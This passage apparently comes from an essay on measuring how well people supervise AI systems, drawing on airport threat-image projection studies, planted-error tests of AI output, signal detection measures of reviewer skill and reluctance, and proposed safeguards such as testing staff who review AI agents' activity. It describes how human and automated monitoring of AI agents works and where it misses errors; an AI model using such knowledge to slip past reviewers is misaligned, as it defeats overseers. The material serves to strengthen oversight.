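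*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Buser and colleagues estimated the *reliability* of the screeners' scores, the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences rather than luck. When the images were hard enough, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took between 357 and 728 images per screener per half-year, and in the last half-year no screener saw enough.

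They then compared the scores with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught the item in 79% of the tests. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of catching the item. The scores therefore reflect a real ability but overstate it, because screeners found projected threats more often than real ones.

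Unrealistic images explain a little of that gap. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that about one image in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The researchers estimate that without such misalignments the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Simple bags mattered more. Detection fell by about 10 percentage points when Riz à Porta and colleagues excluded images of them, and a smuggler would presumably choose a cluttered bag.

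Scores also rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. The system did not record usable data on false alarms, so a screener who rejected every bag would score 100% on this measure. Screeners who only see projected threats may assume that a suspicious bag is safe once the system indicates that it projected nothing. Covert tests with real items help prevent this.

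### Planting errors in AI output

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, ran a similar test on AI output. Twelve people with teaching experience scored teaching videos, then saw an AI's scores and reasons for the same videos and rated how far they agreed with each score. The researchers had changed more than a quarter of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had planted errors. If a planted error were paired at random with an unaltered score, participants would agree less with the error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% if they were guessing. Errors in ordinary use would probably be harder to catch, because these participants had already scored every video themselves and so many of the AI's scores had been altered.

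Choosing errors of the right difficulty takes work. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in ten research papers to test AI reviewers. The first errors were so basic that the AI models found them easily. Making harder ones required deleting important information from the papers as well as inserting mistakes. Tests of human reviewers would probably need both kinds too, since a shopping agent can mislead by leaving out a cheaper seller as well as by stating a wrong price.

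The number of planted errors matters as much as their difficulty. A reviewer who catches all 50 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of 6%, because someone with that rate would catch 50 in a row about once in 20 attempts. If the AI made 10,000 errors a year, a reviewer with that miss rate would let about 600 through. Showing that the miss rate is below about 1% takes around 300 planted errors without a miss.

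That many planted errors can take a long time to accumulate. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that people at Anthropic review about 50 records of AI agents' activity a week, out of roughly 100,000 that automated monitors flag. If five of each week's 50 contained planted errors, the company would need ten weeks to reach 50 errors and more than a year to reach 300. A person tested at home with one planted error a week would need almost six years to reach 300. Everyday tests can therefore measure groups much better than individuals.

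### Separating skill from readiness to object

A reviewer who starts to catch fewer planted errors may have become worse at recognising them or more reluctant to object. *Signal detection theory* separates the two by also counting how often the reviewer flags good outputs. In the notation of Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, *H* is the share of errors flagged, *F* is the share of good outputs flagged, and

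*d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.8) is 0.84 and Z(0.1) is −1.28. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the reviewer tells errors from good outputs, and is zero for someone who guesses. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence the reviewer needs before objecting, and is higher for more reluctant reviewers.

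The table shows a hypothetical reviewer who catches 80% of errors at first and only 50% later. The last column assumes that 50 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong.

| Reviewer | Errors flagged | Good outputs flagged | *d′* | *c* | Overrides per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 135 |
| Later, if more reluctant | 50% | 2% | 2.05 | 1.03 | 44 |
| Later, if less skilled | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 | 120 |

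The more reluctant reviewer can still tell good outputs from bad almost as well as before but rarely objects. The less skilled reviewer objects to good outputs as often as before but recognises fewer errors. (The criterion rises here too, because the formula measures it from the midpoint between good and bad outputs, and the two now look more alike.) The override rate would mislead a manager in this example, because it falls by two thirds when skill has barely changed and by only a ninth when skill has dropped sharply.

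The two reviewers need different help. The reluctant one may need more time, clearer authority or a reason to care. Marcoccia and colleagues concluded that paying people for accuracy made them more likely to override bad AI advice. If the reluctant reviewer returned to catching 80% of errors, they would wrongly flag about 11% of good outputs, much as before. Urging the less skilled reviewer to object more often would work badly, because to catch 80% of errors they would have to wrongly flag about a third of good outputs. That reviewer needs practice, better information or a colleague who knows the task.

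Reluctance to flag outputs isn't always a fault, however. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows that the best criterion depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose missing an error is ten times as bad as flagging a good output. At the original reviewer's sensitivity, the best criterion is then about 0.3 if 5% of outputs are wrong and about 1.1 if 1% are. The reluctant reviewer's criterion of 1.03 would be much too high at the 5% error rate but almost ideal at 1%.

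Benk and Miller found a shift of this kind in an experiment with 290 people, who judged whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. People who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than people who worked alone, although their accuracy and sensitivity were not measurably different. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but needed no more or less evidence to say yes. Participants were looking for themes, not AI errors, so we can't infer much from the experiment about how often supervisors miss errors. But it shows that recommendations can change how people decide without measurably changing their accuracy.

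### Tests without an answer key

All these measures require knowing which outputs are wrong. For everyday choices, researchers can partly establish this by having people state their preferences before they see any recommendations. A shopper might write down "unscented, under €12, no subscription", and researchers could then plant purchases that break one of those rules. For films, people could rank 50 descriptions unaided, and a recommender could later offer a few from the bottom of the list.

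*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) similarly used people's later choices to test AI agents. The researchers built the agents from 296 people's written instructions or earlier choices between lotteries, then scored each agent against 13 new choices by the same person. Participants also guessed how many choices each agent would predict correctly, which tests their confidence in an AI on a matter of taste.

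People sometimes answer the same question differently, so researchers should ask some questions twice. If participants reverse 15% of their choices within a week, a recommendation that contradicts a single earlier choice is not clearly an error. Tastes can also change during months of use, so researchers could score people against both their original and current preferences and report the two results separately.

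In professional supervision, it can also be hard to say what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interviews. Whether an overseer who accepts this result has missed an error depends on the definition of fairness, and it is unclear whether the overseer must use the AI provider's definition. In everyday life, users can at least decide for themselves what suits their taste.

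| Test | What it measures | Everyday version |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Unaided skill | Cross town without the app |
| Seeded errors | Noticing and objecting | Review purchases, some of which break one's own written rules |
| Appropriate reliance | Telling good advice from bad | Choose between two hotels, see the AI's advice, choose again |
| Calibration | Knowing what one has missed | Guess how many of the month's purchases broke the rules |
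| Comparing recommenders | Noticing whose interests a system serves | Use two versions of a service and identify the one that favours a sponsor |

Schleef's bidding design is a poor model for the last test, because even people who recognised the better algorithm earned the most by bidding nothing. Asking people directly which algorithm is better, with a small prize for the right answer, would be clearer. Someone guessing on 20 such questions would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

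*SusBench* (2025) added *dark patterns*, designs that steer people into choices against their interests, to ordinary web tasks and gave the tasks to 29 people and five AI agents. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had 22 people do tasks containing dark patterns themselves and also oversee an agent doing them. Comparing the two roles can show whether people overlook a trick as supervisors that they would avoid when doing the task themselves. However, the participants watched recordings of the agent, which is less demanding than supervising it live.

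### The missing long-term study

These tests could be the final stage of an experiment on whether the effects of everyday delegation carry over to supervising AI, the least tested part of the four-step claim. Researchers might recruit 600 adults, give them all a seeded-error test, and randomly assign half to rely heavily on recommenders for six months. That group would follow a navigation app's routes, let playlists run, use a shopping agent and send AI-drafted replies. The other half would make most of these choices themselves. Usage records would show whether participants followed their assignment.

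Everyone would then supervise an AI system that was new to them, such as an assistant that manages a household's bills and travel. Most of its outputs would be good, but 20 would contain planted errors. Some errors would resemble the delegated choices, such as a needlessly long route to the station, and others would be of a different kind, such as a bill that contradicts the contract. The researchers would also count how often people objected to good outputs.

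If heavy use has weakened particular skills, heavy users should have lower sensitivity mainly on familiar kinds of task. If it has created a general habit of deferring, their criterion should be higher on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and paying them for accuracy should lower it quickly. If delegation has freed attention for higher-level control, heavy users should do at least as well as the others, and perhaps better at noticing that the assistant renewed a contract the household meant to cancel.

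Detecting a small effect would require a large study. Suppose each person is tested on 20 planted errors, and people's true catch rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The researchers would then need about 220 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the average catch rate from 50% to 45%. Starting with 300 per group would allow for dropouts.

Adults who join such a study have already used recommenders for years. The light users might be regaining old skills while the heavy users stayed the same, in which case the experiment would measure the benefit of cutting back. It would also miss whether people who grew up with these systems failed to learn the skills at all. To study that, researchers would have to recruit people at the start, such as teenagers about to get their first phone or people who have just moved to a city.

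### Safeguards in organisations

Organisations can already test their own reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in agents' output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. They also recommend regular work without AI and moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. ThinkTech suggests one day a month of manual work and a quarterly exercise with the AI switched off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training people on cases where the AI is known to be wrong, and requiring a reason for agreeing with it as well as for disagreeing. If only disagreement requires a written reason, agreeing takes less effort.

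Other industries already use some of these safeguards. The European Union requires extra training for airport screeners whose projection scores fall below a threshold. Pistillo and colleagues note that US clinical laboratories must process, alongside patients' samples, test samples whose results only the examiners know, or face sanctions. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied usually changed position about every 20 minutes, although the study did not test whether this helped. Pilots and reactor operators must keep in practice, as described earlier.

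Safeguards for supervising AI have been tested much less. Dong and colleagues tested 12 experts, and Anthropic planted one dangerous request in each of 1,053 hired testers' sessions. Outside testers have planted failures to test two companies' automated reviewers, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test that planted errors to check the staff who review AI agents' work inside the leading AI companies. They propose that companies report the results of such tests to the government, including how often people reject deliberately flawed proposals for major decisions. They expect the results to overstate everyday performance, because reviewers who suspect a test behave differently.

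One round of testing would not be enough, because a safeguard's effect could fade over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations, then drifted back toward their earlier practice.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge people's performance. Reviewers may also start trying to raise their scores instead of reviewing carefully. If managers set a target for overrides, the easiest way to meet it is to reject good outputs, so a fair score has to count good outputs rejected as well as errors missed.

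The company behind a recommender that people use at home can most easily plant errors to test whether they notice, but it has little reason to reveal how rarely its customers spot bad recommendations. A consumer organisation could run the test instead, with volunteers who agree in advance to receive a few bad recommendations and get their money back for any they accept.
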